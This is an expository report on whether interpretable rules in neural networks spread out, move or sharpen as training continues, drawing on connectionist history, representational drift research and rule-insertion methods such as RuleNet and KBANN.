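# Whether Readable Rules in Neural Networks Disperse as Training Continues

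## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs examples through the network, scores the outputs with a formula called the loss, and repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough training, the outputs often follow rules short enough to state in a sentence. For example, a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, mostly makes verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of networks, can sometimes find the parts responsible for such a rule and confirm the finding by altering those parts. The finding may not stay true, because training usually continues after researchers have examined the network. One conjecture is that a readable rule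 tends to spread back into the rest of the network as training continues, unless something in the training keeps it separate.

A system can follow a rule without containing it. A falling stone covers a distance proportional to the square of the time since its release. This short law holds very well, but it isn't stored anywhere in the stone. If the stone breaks in two, both halves still follow the law, so neither half depended on the other for it. A chess program, by contrast, contains a few lines of code that determine how the knight moves. If someone deletes them, the program can no longer move its knights but otherwise still plays.

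A trained network may follow a rule of grammar roughly as a stone follows the law of gravity, without containing a part that corresponds to the rule. The comparison is loose in one respect, because all stones fall in the same way, whereas a network with random weights has no grammar. The rule must therefore depend on the weights somehow. Separability is the degree to which a rule sits in parts of the network that somebody could change without disturbing the rest.

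### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction goes back to connectionism, a movement that grew up in the 1980s and modeled the mind with networks of simple units instead of programs made of explicit rules. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart compared two ways of storing items in such a network. A local scheme gives each item its own unit, while a distributed scheme represents each item as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in many patterns. Storing a new item in a distributed scheme involves very small changes to many connections, and each connection helps to store many items, so no item has a single location.

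Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Its pattern for chimpanzees has a part shared by all apes and a part specific to chimpanzees. The network links the new fact to both parts, so it also raises its estimate that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, the corrections undo the link to the shared part, leaving only the link to the chimpanzee part. If it learns instead that the other apes like onions, the fact becomes linked to the shared part, and the network follows a rule about apes without having a separate unit for it. So even in this toy case, further training can change where knowledge is stored, and here it narrows the location.

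Hinton and colleagues presented distributed representation as one way to implement more abstract schemes, including rule systems, not as an argument against rules. They also expected representations in a large system to be "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", with separate modules for very different jobs and distributed patterns inside each module.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected the assumption, held by most cognitive scientists, that a fluent speaker applies grammatical rules unconsciously, much as a beginner applies them consciously. On his account, each connection is a soft constraint (if this unit is active, that one probably should be too), and the network's answer depends on all the constraints together. At a coarser level of description, the network can look as if it is applying hard rules. He compared the two levels to quantum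 and classical mechanics: the rules approximate the large-scale behaviour, and part of the theorist's job is to work out where the approximation holds.

He also used the idea to explain why children who have been saying "went" start saying "goed". The connections that produce "went" also handle other verbs. When the child learns many regular verbs, strong new connections favour "-ed", and the old ones are too weak to produce "went" until more practice repairs them. Learning one thing can therefore disrupt other knowledge stored in the same connections.

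Smolensky's account of practice comes closest to the present conjecture. A beginner keeps a rule in memory as a verbal instruction, retrieves it and follows it step by step. Each use also serves as a training example, and ordinary learning slowly builds weights that lead directly from input to output. Eventually the direct route finishes before the slow one has retrieved its first rule. The stored rule then remains intact but unused, whereas under the present conjecture it would disperse. Smolensky was describing what a network could do in principle, and he admitted that most connectionist systems of his day did no rule interpretation.

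Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, a philosopher and a developmental psychologist, also asked in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993) whether the system itself can use what it knows. They granted that a network gains something by combining its knowledge of a domain into one structure, but it can then hardly use any part of that knowledge on its own. In a passage that Dennett quotes in *Learning and Labeling* (1993), they describe such knowledge as being "in the system" but not yet knowledge "to the system". Dennett compares this to a newly hatched cuckoo that pushes the other eggs out of the nest without understanding why the behaviour benefits it, though a biologist can state the reason exactly.

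Clark and Karmiloff-Smith held that children who have mastered a task go on to redescribe what they know in a form they can use for other tasks. According to a passage quoted in *Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021), networks stop at implicit knowledge, which is only the starting point for children. McClelland, who built some of the networks they had in mind, wrote that their point about standard networks still seemed correct. In *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, Abrahamsen (1993) added that a simple network can therefore match every output of a multi-step procedure even though nothing in its activity corresponds to the steps.

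Clark and Karmiloff-Smith cared about what the system can do with its own knowledge. Interpretability researchers use a weaker standard and call a structure readable if an outsider can find it, describe it and confirm it by intervening. A network might well contain a structure that is readable in this sense but that the network cannot use for any other task.

### The working vocabulary

A language model given the words "The keys to the cabinet" should predict "are" as the next word, because the subject is "keys"; "is" would agree with the nearer noun, "cabinet". As the model processes the words, its units take on numerical values called activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, usually as a direction in its activations. In this example, the relevant feature is "the subject is plural". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a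 survey of the field, sets two requirements for a feature: its activation must predict the presence of the property, and it must causally affect the behaviour in question.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each word position that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after $L$ layers is

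$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input word, $a_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$'s attention heads (components that move information between positions), and $m_k$ is the contribution of its neurons. One head might copy "plural subject" from the position of "keys" to the position of "cabinet", where the prediction is due, and a few neurons in a later layer might turn it into a preference for "are". A set of components and connections that together carry out one identifiable computation, as these would, is a circuit.

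A researcher can test such an explanation with an ablation, which means removing the head, or replacing its output with an average over many sentences, and checking whether the preference for "are" drops sharply. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to tell plural subjects from singular ones from the activations alone, gives weaker evidence. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

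Neurons and features seldom match one to one. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so a neuron that responds to plural subjects may also respond to cooking terms. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. They hope that one of these features will represent only plural subjects.

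Researchers can follow a rule through training using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular moments. For example, they can run the same ablation on checkpoints from step 10,000 and step 100,000. Weight decay, a term in training that shrinks the weights and in effect penalises the sum of their squares, will matter repeatedly in this report.

### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

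Suppose that at some checkpoint a network computes a rule using a readable structure. The conjecture is that if training continues and no pressure keeps that structure separate, it will tend to disperse, meaning that the network will still compute the same rule but with more components and in a way that is harder to isolate. A pressure is anything in the training, whether data, loss, penalty or architecture, that favours one internal arrangement over another.

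The structure can also change in three other ways. Replacement means the network stops using one rule and starts using another. Relocation means the same rule moves to different components. Sharpening means fewer components, or more cleanly separated ones, carry the rule.

Dispersal, relocation and replacement are easy to confuse in practice. Suppose a researcher finds three attention heads at an early checkpoint whose removal eliminates 90 percent of the model's preference for "are". At a late checkpoint, removing the same three heads has almost no effect. The rule may have dispersed, but relocation would give the same result, and replacement could too. Measuring only the model's accuracy would not distinguish them either. Barez and colleagues warn that when developers keep updating a model after release, the mechanism behind a behaviour may change without affecting measured performance.

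Three measurements would separate the cases. The first finds the size of the smallest set of components whose removal produces the same 90 percent loss, searching again at each checkpoint. The second compares the members of those sets across checkpoints. The third tests which of two candidate rules the model follows, using inputs on which the rules disagree. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", agreement with the subject gives "are" and agreement with the nearest noun gives "is". "The keys to the cabinets" would not distinguish the rules because both give "are".

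| Outcome | Size of the smallest set | Members of the set | Answers where the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | grows | many new ones, perhaps beside the old | unchanged |
| Replacement | may grow, shrink or stay | may change or stay | switch to the other rule |
| Relocation | about the same | mostly different | unchanged |
| Sharpening | shrinks, or the same size with less overlap with other tasks | often some of the old ones | unchanged |

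Relocation and dispersal can occur together in a real network. For example, a rule might move to later layers and also spread out there.

If a network holds two copies of a mechanism, removing either one alone does nothing, so researchers counting the components involved have to remove them jointly. They should also try the reverse test of keeping the candidate set and ablating everything else. Barez and colleagues mention the related hydra effect, in which other components make up for a removed one. The count also depends on what is treated as a component. A feature that lies along a single direction may involve thousands of neurons, and if that direction turns during training, the number of neurons involved can jump while the number of features stays at one. The claim of dispersal would be much weaker if it held for neurons but not for features. Since the conjecture concerns separability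 as well as number, it also matters what else breaks when components are removed. Three heads that serve only agreement can be removed more cleanly than three that also handle quotation marks.

A probe or sparse autoencoder fitted at one checkpoint may also fail at the next just because the directions representing the rule have moved. A new one might still read the rule, so the researcher would have to fit one at the later checkpoint before concluding that the rule has dispersed.

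The qualifier "unless something keeps it separate" can make the conjecture impossible to refute, because anyone who finds a rule that stayed sharp can attribute it to a pressure nobody had noticed. A fair test requires naming the pressure beforehand, training one network with it and an otherwise identical network without it (or removing it partway through), and comparing the counts.

### Why one might believe it, and why not

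Nobody seems to have tested this conjecture in its general form, and most of the evidence for and against it comes from experiments run for other reasons.

The main reason to believe the claim is that the loss depends on the outputs, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs get the same loss, even if one is easier to read. If a readable arrangement is one of a great many that work equally well, nothing in particular keeps ordinary training there. For example, the whole internal code of a small linear network can be rotated without changing any output.

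Distributed codes can also use the hardware more efficiently. Hinton and colleagues considered units that each respond to a zone of a $k$-dimensional space of possible inputs. With $n$ zones of radius $r$, the accuracy with which the units jointly locate a point is proportional to $nr^{k-1}$. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by $2^5 = 32$, although each unit alone locates the point less precisely. The advantage disappears when many things have to be represented close together at once. Hinton and colleagues also made a remark close to the conjecture, that coarseness tends to increase when such representations interact, and that units probably have to inhibit their neighbours to counteract this. But they were discussing signals passing between groups of units, not changes during training, and they left the issue to further research.

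Results from deliberate pruning point to the same conclusion. Abrahamsen describes skeletonization, a 1989 technique in which Mozer and Smolensky evaluated the units of a fully trained network and removed the least relevant. This extra step made the network leaner and less distributed, but it then fitted the training examples less well.

The conjecture may be wrong because training also favours simple solutions. A rule that covers ten thousand sentences can take far fewer weights than memorising each sentence separately, and weight decay shrinks weights that do not help lower the loss. Over a long run, this could remove unneeded weights and make the rule easier to find than it was at the start.

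If "simple" means having a small sum of squared weights, which is what weight decay encourages, a simpler network may well be no easier to read. Suppose a network must pass a signal through at full strength. It can use one path with two weights of 1, or ten parallel paths that each have two weights of $1/\sqrt{10}$ and pass a tenth of the signal. The sum of squares is 2 in both cases, so weight decay gives the network no reason to prefer the single path. A penalty on the sum of absolute values would, because that sum is 2 for the single path and about 6.3 for the ten. If ten units already carry the signal and the network only has to read it off, weight decay favours spreading the weight across them, since one weight of 1 has a squared sum of 1, while ten weights of 0.1 have a squared sum of 0.1.

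## Drift among equally good solutions in a small linear network

A network can spread a feature over more units without changing its outputs. The smallest example is a layer of two linear units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the input contains a feature of strength $x$ and only the first unit carries it, with an incoming weight of 1. The next layer multiplies that unit's output by a weight of 1, so the final output is $x$.

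Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives both units an incoming weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, so each carries $0.71x$. If the next layer undoes the rotation by multiplying each unit by 0.71, the output is still $0.5x + 0.5x = x$. The squared incoming weights still sum to 1, so weight decay penalises both arrangements equally. The sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41, so a sparsity penalty on that sum would favour the original arrangement.

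Suppose also that the second unit carried another feature, $y$, before the rotation. Ablating the first unit then would remove $x$ and leave $y$ intact. After the rotation, the units hold $0.71(x-y)$ and $0.71(x+y)$, and ablating the first one makes the next layer output $(x+y)/2$ for both features, so removing a unit no longer removes just one feature. The features have dispersed over neurons, but each still lies along a single direction, so a researcher who knew the angle could remove one without affecting the other.

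A pair of linear layers computes $WUx$, where $U$ holds the incoming weights and $W$ the outgoing ones. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W$ with $WQ$ and $U$ with $Q^{-1}U$ leaves the output unchanged because the two changes cancel. Weight decay restricts $Q$ to rotations and reflections. For example, doubling the first unit's incoming weight from 1 to 2 and halving its outgoing weight from 1 to 0.5 preserves the output, but it raises the sum of their squares from 2 to 4.25.

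In a wide layer, nearly all rotations spread a feature across many units. A random direction in a layer of 100 units usually puts less than a tenth of the feature's squared weight on any one unit. Random motion from a readable arrangement will therefore almost certainly lead away from it, even if nothing pushes the network that way. If the features are already spread out, the same motion only changes how they are spread.

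ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero, blocks most of these rotations. For an input that contains only the second feature ($x=0$, $y=1$), the rotated units hold $-0.71$ and $0.71$. ReLU turns the first value into 0, so the next layer outputs 0.5 for both features instead of 0 and 1. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the only linear changes that can be undone after ReLU are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. Neither of these changes spreads a feature over more units.

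Even so, some freedom remains, because training could use spare units to replace one ReLU unit with ten parallel paths without increasing the weight decay penalty. Some pairs of matrices in a transformer also have no nonlinearity between them. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of the key and query matrices, which together determine how strongly an attention head at one word position draws on another.

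### A random walk along the minimum

Research on such motion comes largely from neuroscience. Over days and weeks, different neurons come to respond to a familiar place or smell, although the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift and have observed it in the hippocampus, the visual cortex and the piriform cortex, which processes smells. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) distinguishes it from learning and forgetting, in which performance also changes. In the piriform cortex, responses to familiar smells drifted more slowly than responses to unfamiliar ones. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, asked whether the noise in ordinary training could explain this difference.

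Their network has $n$ inputs, a hidden layer of $p \geq n$ linear units and $n$ outputs, and its task is to reproduce its input. The loss on one example is

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - WUx \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\left(\lVert W \rVert^2 + \lVert U \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of weight decay. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step it receives one fresh example, and the weights move down the slope of that example's loss by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. The slope differs from example to example, so the weights keep jittering even after the average loss has stopped falling.

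The weight settings with the lowest average loss form a continuous surface, the minimum-loss manifold. On this surface the outgoing weights mirror the incoming ones ($U = W^T$), and

$$WW^T = I - \gamma\Sigma^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma$ describes how the inputs vary together. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.04, the network reproduces each input at 96 percent of its strength. Any rotation of the hidden layer gives another point on the surface.

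Pashakhanloo and Koulakov split each update into a part that moves the network off the manifold and a part that moves it along the manifold. The loss is higher off the manifold, so later updates pull the network back, and its distance from the manifold fluctuates within a fixed range. Nothing pulls the network back when it moves along the manifold, so the small displacements accumulate into a random walk, or diffusion, and the code in the hidden layer slowly rotates.

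The motion along the surface arises indirectly. When the network is exactly on the manifold, every example pushes it straight off. Once one example has displaced it, the next can also push it sideways, in proportion to the displacement. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs with variance 1, the resulting diffusion rate is

$$D = \frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{16(1-\gamma)}(n-1)(n+2)$$

and the mean squared angle through which a representation turns in $t$ steps is about $2Dt$. Squaring the step size contributes two powers of $\eta$, and the variance of the displacement contributes the third.

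Weight decay appears in this formula because it stops the network from reproducing any input perfectly. With $\gamma = 0$, the slope of every example's loss would be zero on the manifold, and the drift would stop. Weight decay is therefore the source of the noise that moves the network between rotations, even though its penalty is the same for all of them.

The drift can be extremely slow. With $n=10$, $\gamma=0.04$ and $\eta=0.005$, which Pashakhanloo and Koulakov used in simulations, the formula implies that a representation typically takes roughly 200 billion steps to turn by one radian (57 degrees). Multiplying the learning rate by ten would shorten this to about 200 million steps. They tested their theory by training more than 10,000 copies of the network from the same starting point on different random samples, and the measured rates closely matched the predictions.

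The hidden layer rotates as a rigid body, so apart from small fluctuations the angles between representations don't change. A researcher would therefore see large changes in individual units but almost none in which inputs have similar representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports that a linear decoder fitted to a network's initial representations soon fails during a random walk among equivalent solutions. The network's own next layer keeps working only because training continually readjusts it. In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, performance deteriorated when the hidden weights drifted at random while the readout weights stayed frozen.

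The rotation also stays within the space that the representations already occupy. Suppose ten features start on ten separate units and ten more units are silent. SGD noise would mix the features among the first ten units without spreading them to the silent ones, whereas independent random noise in the weights would eventually spread them across all twenty. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's result implies that features would disperse in a network that starts with one feature per unit. They didn't observe this directly, because their network didn't start that way and they measured angles, not the number of units that carried each stimulus.

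To model a familiar smell, they presented one fixed stimulus with probability $\alpha$ and drew the other inputs at random. The frequent stimulus drifted more slowly than the others at every $\alpha$ they examined. When it makes up half of all inputs, it drifts at about 46 percent of the others' rate, according to their formula for large $n$. But by the same formula, it drifts nearly four times as fast as it would if it were no more frequent than the rest, because its presence speeds up drift across the whole layer. If rules behaved like these stimuli, a common rule would stay where a researcher found it for longer than a rare one in the same network, but it would still drift.

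### Noise from inputs the network ignores

Drift can also occur without weight decay if some of the input is irrelevant to the task. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) analyses four networks that keep receiving new examples after learning their task. Two learn by Hebbian rules, which strengthen connections between units that are active together. The other two, trained by SGD, are an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input through a narrow hidden layer, and a two-layer network that learns a given linear mapping with weight decay. The Hebbian networks and the autoencoder keep the directions in which the data vary most and discard the others.

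In the simplest data, the $m$ directions that the network keeps have variance 1, and the other $n-m$ have a smaller variance $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is much less than 1, the drift rate in both Hebbian networks is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{\eta^3\lambda^2}{8}(m-1)(n-m)$$

The autoencoder's formula has 32 in place of 8, and $m$ is the width of its hidden layer. Doubling the variance of the ignored inputs therefore quadruples the drift, and removing those inputs stops it. In a simulation of a Hebbian network that kept 30 directions, increasing the number of inputs from 50 to 80 raised the number of ignored directions from 20 to 50. The code changed faster, as the theory predicts; the formula gives a rate 2.5 times as high.

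The ignored inputs have this effect because they are mixed with relevant ones. In that Hebbian network, the network already produces the correct output for an example with only relevant content and no output for an example with only irrelevant content, so neither changes the weights. An example that contains both changes the weights and moves the network off its solution, and later examples can then push it along the manifold.

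In the network with weight decay, the irrelevant inputs add to drift that would occur anyway. If the task depends on $k$ directions and weight decay is weak compared with $\lambda$, the rate is

$$D \approx \frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{16}(k-1)\left(k+2+(n-k)\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $k=30$, $n=50$ and $\lambda=1$, the last bracket rises from 32 to 42, so the ignored inputs increase the drift by about 31 percent.

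Pashakhanloo found the same pattern with MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. In an autoencoder with two hidden units, the codes of ten sample digits rotated roughly as a group between steps 16,000 and 100,000. Another experiment used 20-dimensional data and varied the width of the hidden layer. Drift first increased with width, because a wider layer can rotate in more directions, then fell to zero at a width of 20, where the network used all of the input.

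One of the simulations used a nonlinear network with ten hidden units, trained to output a position on a ring despite six irrelevant noise inputs. After training, each unit responded to its own stretch of the ring. Between 1.25 million and 5 million steps, the units exchanged stretches, while the similarity between the codes for any two positions stayed stable. More noise made the code change faster. This looks like relocation, since each unit still covered a limited stretch of the ring, but a different one. The demonstration is small, and the derivations apply only to linear networks.

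### Drift with a direction

Drift among solutions with the same loss can be systematic rather than a random walk. Ziyin and colleagues prove that when one layer's weights can grow while another's shrink without changing the loss, as in the example of doubling one weight and halving the other, the noise in SGD pushes the network towards a single balance point regardless of where it started. Their theorem covers this kind of rescaling but not pure rotations.

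Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) found some evidence against dispersal in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor, and added a little random noise to every weight update. The loss soon levelled off, but they kept training for much longer. As they did, more and more hidden units stopped responding to any input, and the units that remained active responded more specifically to the animal's position, although the researchers had added no penalty to encourage this.

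Ratzon and colleagues then varied the task, the learning rule and the noise over 1,151 simulations. Nearly all the networks converged quickly and then moved slowly in a consistent direction. Most ended with fewer active units. The main exception was when noise was added to the target outputs instead of the weights. This silenced fewer units, although activity still became sparser. Networks trained with plain gradient descent and no noise did not change after convergence.

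They explain the direction of the drift by the shape of the loss around each solution. Their toy example is the loss $(xy)^2$, which is zero everywhere on the $x$-axis. Suppose the network is at $x=3$ and noise moves $y$ to 0.1. The slope is then 1.8 in the $y$ direction and 0.06 in the $x$ direction, so the next step mainly corrects $y$ but also reduces $x$ slightly. The step also reduces $x$ if noise moves $y$ to $-0.1$. Over many steps the network moves towards small $x$, where the loss rises less steeply on either side. In a ReLU network, silent units make the loss flat in this way, because small changes to their weights don't affect the output.

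This is compatible with the random walk in the linear network. Rotating that network also rotates the loss surface around it without changing its steepness, so no point on the manifold is flatter than any other. Ratzon and colleagues also found that directed drift eventually becomes undirected, with overall sparsity staying constant while individual units keep changing what they respond to. They reran a network that Qin and colleagues had used in 2023 to demonstrate random-walk drift, and found that sparsity increased for a long period before the stage described in the original paper. Researchers who start measuring late may therefore see only undirected drift.

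Recordings from CA1, a part of the hippocampus, fit this sequence. In four datasets from mice and rats that were new to an environment or had known it for only a few days, the number or share of active cells fell over time, while the remaining cells carried more information about position. Neither measure changed in a fifth dataset, from mice that had spent six to nine days in the environment. The experiments differed in species, arena and recording method, so comparing them is not a controlled test of how familiarity affects drift.

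This evidence favours the sharpening of readable rules over their dispersal, but it is incomplete because Ratzon and colleagues counted the active units in the whole layer, not the smallest set that any one behaviour depended on. Their result also shows that a researcher could easily overlook a pressure towards sparsity. The combination of noise and ReLU units favoured sparsity even though the training objective contained no term for it.

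### Evidence from larger networks

Drift also occurs in larger nonlinear networks. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained an 18-layer image-recognition network on a series of tasks while replaying stored examples from earlier ones. The network stayed accurate on the first task, but its internal code for those images kept changing, faster in later layers than in early ones, though images of the same class still clustered together. They also trained a recurrent network, which processes inputs over time, on 18 tasks. Its accuracy was almost always at least 95 percent, although the correlation between its earliest and latest codes for the same trials fell to 0.59.

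Si and Qin then added a penalty that anchored the image network's code for the first task. A stronger anchor reduced the drift without reducing accuracy on that task, but the network learned new tasks less well. This is close to a fair test of whether a pressure keeps a structure in place, but Si and Qin measured how much the code changed and did not measure how many units carried it. Evidence from language models has the same gap. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) found that the set of neurons carrying Python constructs was still changing at the last checkpoint, but the constructs could have been moving to different neurons just as easily as spreading across more of them.

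The linear network shows that noise alone is enough to disperse a readable arrangement if training does not favour that arrangement over its rotations. In large networks, training may favour some arrangements over others. ReLU rules out most rotations, and noise can favour sparse solutions. Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, sets a separate step size for each weight, so unlike SGD it does not treat rotated arrangements alike. These experiments also do not show dispersal in large nonlinear networks, because none of them tracked how many components carried a readable structure as training continued.

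## Rules written into a network and then trained further

Researchers can track a rule through training more easily if they insert it themselves, because they then know which weights encoded it at the start. Several groups inserted rules into networks in the early 1990s, mainly to make them more accurate or easier to understand. None set out to measure dispersal, but their results are relevant to it.

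### Returning the weights to the nearest rule

In *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky describe RuleNet, a network that learns to turn one string of four symbols into another. A small set of rules generates the examples. One rule applies if the first symbol belongs to the category {f, g, h} or the third belongs to {a, b, c, d, i}. The output is then the fourth input symbol, the letter h, the second symbol and the first, so "hedk" becomes "kheh". The network is given only the strings and has to learn both the categories and the rules.

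RuleNet has one condition unit for each rule, and each condition unit controls its own set of action weights, which copy symbols from input slots to output slots. The condition units compete, and each set of action weights contributes to the output in proportion to its condition unit's activation.

The weights express an exact rule only if they fit a template. Suppose there are three categories, so a condition unit has three weights for each slot. A unit that detects the second category in slot 2 should have the weights $(0, \varphi, 0)$ for that slot, zeros for the other slots and a bias of $-0.5\varphi$. Gradient descent might produce 0.3, 4.1 and 0.2 for slot 2 and other small values elsewhere. Projection replaces the learned weights with the closest template, which in the simplest case means keeping the 4.1 and setting the other weights to zero.

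RuleNet starts training with a single rule. After 500 to 5,000 passes through the examples (epochs), the procedure projects the weights, reads off the rules, puts the projected weights back and adds another rule. Training has to continue because the early rules cover only some of the examples and depend on unfinished categories. In one run, RuleNet had two rules covering 24.5 percent of the examples at epoch 8,000, three covering 52 percent at epoch 12,000, and five covering all of them at epoch 20,000. The rule for "hedk" had its final form at epoch 8,000, although one of its categories still lacked the letter d. None of the other early rules reached the final set unchanged.

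McMillan and colleagues tested RuleNet on four sets of rules, training it on about 5 percent of the possible strings. RuleNet got every test string right. A standard network fitted the training strings equally well but got only 7 to 35 percent of the test strings right, and a network with nearly the same structure as RuleNet but no rule templates got 7 to 27 percent. This gain can't be attributed to projection alone, because RuleNet also had built-in constraints on its weights, and its templates matched the form of the rules that had generated the data. A fairer comparison would have used a copy of RuleNet that kept the constraints but skipped the projections.

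The repeated projection pushes the network to keep its rules separable. If part of a rule spreads into other weights over a few thousand epochs, the next projection removes it from them. Between projections, a decay term has a similar but weaker effect, because it shrinks all of a condition unit's weights except the largest in each slot. RuleNet therefore supports the "unless" part of the conjecture, since its rules stayed readable under strong pressure to do so. Testing the rest would require stopping the projections and the decay once the rules were correct, then continuing to train.

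### Revising logical rules by gradient descent

In KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), researchers insert the rules once and then train the network with ordinary gradient descent. Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a rule that A is true if B, C and D are true and E is false. The rule becomes one unit with a weight of 4 from each of B, C and D, and a weight of $-4$ from E. The bias, which the unit subtracts from its total input, is $(P - \tfrac{1}{2}) \times 4$, where $P$ is the number of conditions that must be true. Here $P$ is 3, so the bias is 10.

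If B, C and D are on and E is off, the unit's net input is $12 - 10 = 2$, and its activation is about 0.88. Turning D off lowers the net input to $8 - 10 = -2$ and the activation to about 0.12. Turning E on instead has the same effect. The unit therefore behaves almost like the logical rule, but gradient descent can adjust its weights and bias slightly.

The conclusion of one rule can be a condition of another, so a set of rules becomes a layered network with a named unit for each intermediate conclusion. KBANN also adds links with weights near zero between neighbouring layers, in case the rules omit something relevant. Training could spread a rule across many of these links.

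Towell and Shavlik tested the method on promoters, short stretches of DNA that mark where a gene begins. Rules from the biological literature required a promoter to have the right letters in two regions, called minus-35 and minus-10, and the right "conformation", or twist. These rules were too strict and matched none of the 53 promoters in the data. Training corrected them but left a network of about 3,000 links.

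Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe how to turn such a network back into rules. Their method groups the links into each unit by weight, gives every link in a group the group's average weight, and deletes groups that don't affect whether the unit is on. It then retrains the biases and writes each unit as a rule of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". For example, a unit might have three links with weights of 6.1 and four with weights of 1.1. If the four weak links can never change whether the unit is on, the method drops them, and the rule becomes "at least two of these three conditions hold".

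The rules extracted from the promoter network after training resembled those originally written into it. They still required the minus-35 and minus-10 regions, and one of the four minus-35 rules had its original form. Most of the others now accepted a partial match where the originals had required every letter to match, and the conformation rules had disappeared. Most of these changes replaced the original rules rather than dispersing them. The original rules gave wrong answers on the training data, so training had to change what the network computed. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, also extracted rules for features that the network had constructed during training.

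### Whether the units kept their meaning

The extraction method assumes that training does not significantly alter the meaning of the units, so each extracted rule keeps the name its unit had before training, such as "minus-10". Towell and Shavlik wrote that the meanings "usually are quite stable" in the networks they examined, but they gave no measurements, and they cited a 1986 paper in which Richard Sutton doubted that this held in general. They also noted that if the original rules lack a term the task needs, training adapts existing units to fill the gap, and the meaning of those units can shift a lot.

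How recognisable the rules are therefore depends partly on the method. It assumes the rules' names but takes their conditions from the trained weights, so a badly scrambled unit would have produced a rule that made little biological sense. The method also simplifies the network before extracting rules, so it could produce a neat rule for a unit whose behaviour also depends on many weak links.

There is some evidence that this happened. The extracted rules gave the same answer as the network on 99 percent of the promoter training examples. On a second DNA task, finding the points where cells cut out surplus DNA, they agreed on 93 percent. But on the examples the network got wrong, agreement fell to 10 percent for promoters and 31 percent for the second task. Towell and Shavlik attribute such mismatches mostly to the combined effect of weak links that the rules omit.

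A similar pattern appeared in artificial problems where the correct rules were known and the inserted rules had been deliberately corrupted. In all but one of the plotted cases, the extracted rules reached perfect accuracy with fewer training examples than the network needed. Spurious correlations spread over many weak links had caused the network's errors. This suggests that training distributed some computation across the network, but the strong links still carried a recoverable rule.

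Inserted rules can also be hard to remove. In seven of the 15 corrupted versions of one artificial problem, the network never fit the training examples. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that it would abandon the bad rules and learn as if from scratch.

These experiments don't test what happens over a long training run. Training stopped when every example was nearly right, after 500 presentations of each example, or when accuracy had not improved over five presentations of each. "Quite stable" therefore describes units that had just finished learning. A better test would continue training well past that point, then compare each named unit's activation with its original rule on new inputs. It would also ablate the unit to see what else depends on it.

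Towell and Shavlik did consider adding pressures to keep the rules readable. Their paper on KBANN describes an optional penalty for moving weights away from their inserted values:

$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{(\omega_i - \omega_i^{\text{init}})^2}{1 + (\omega_i - \omega_i^{\text{init}})^2}$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight by 1 adds a penalty of $\lambda/2$, and no move adds more than $\lambda$, so strong evidence can still overturn a rule. According to Towell and Shavlik, the main effect was to make trained networks easier to interpret, though they didn't use the penalty in that paper's experiments. In the paper on extraction, they planned to cluster the weights periodically during training, much as RuleNet does. They expected this to keep the rules comprehensible throughout training. Ordinary training turned the rules into what they called a "black-boxish" network,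 and extraction then made them readable again. Their expectation is close to the present conjecture, but they reported no comparison.

### When encoded states stay distinct

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of a's. A recurrent network can imitate an automaton by using one pattern of activation for each state, but the patterns have to remain distinct over a long string. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, observed that networks trained to behave like automata can perform worse on longer strings because their internal states are unstable.

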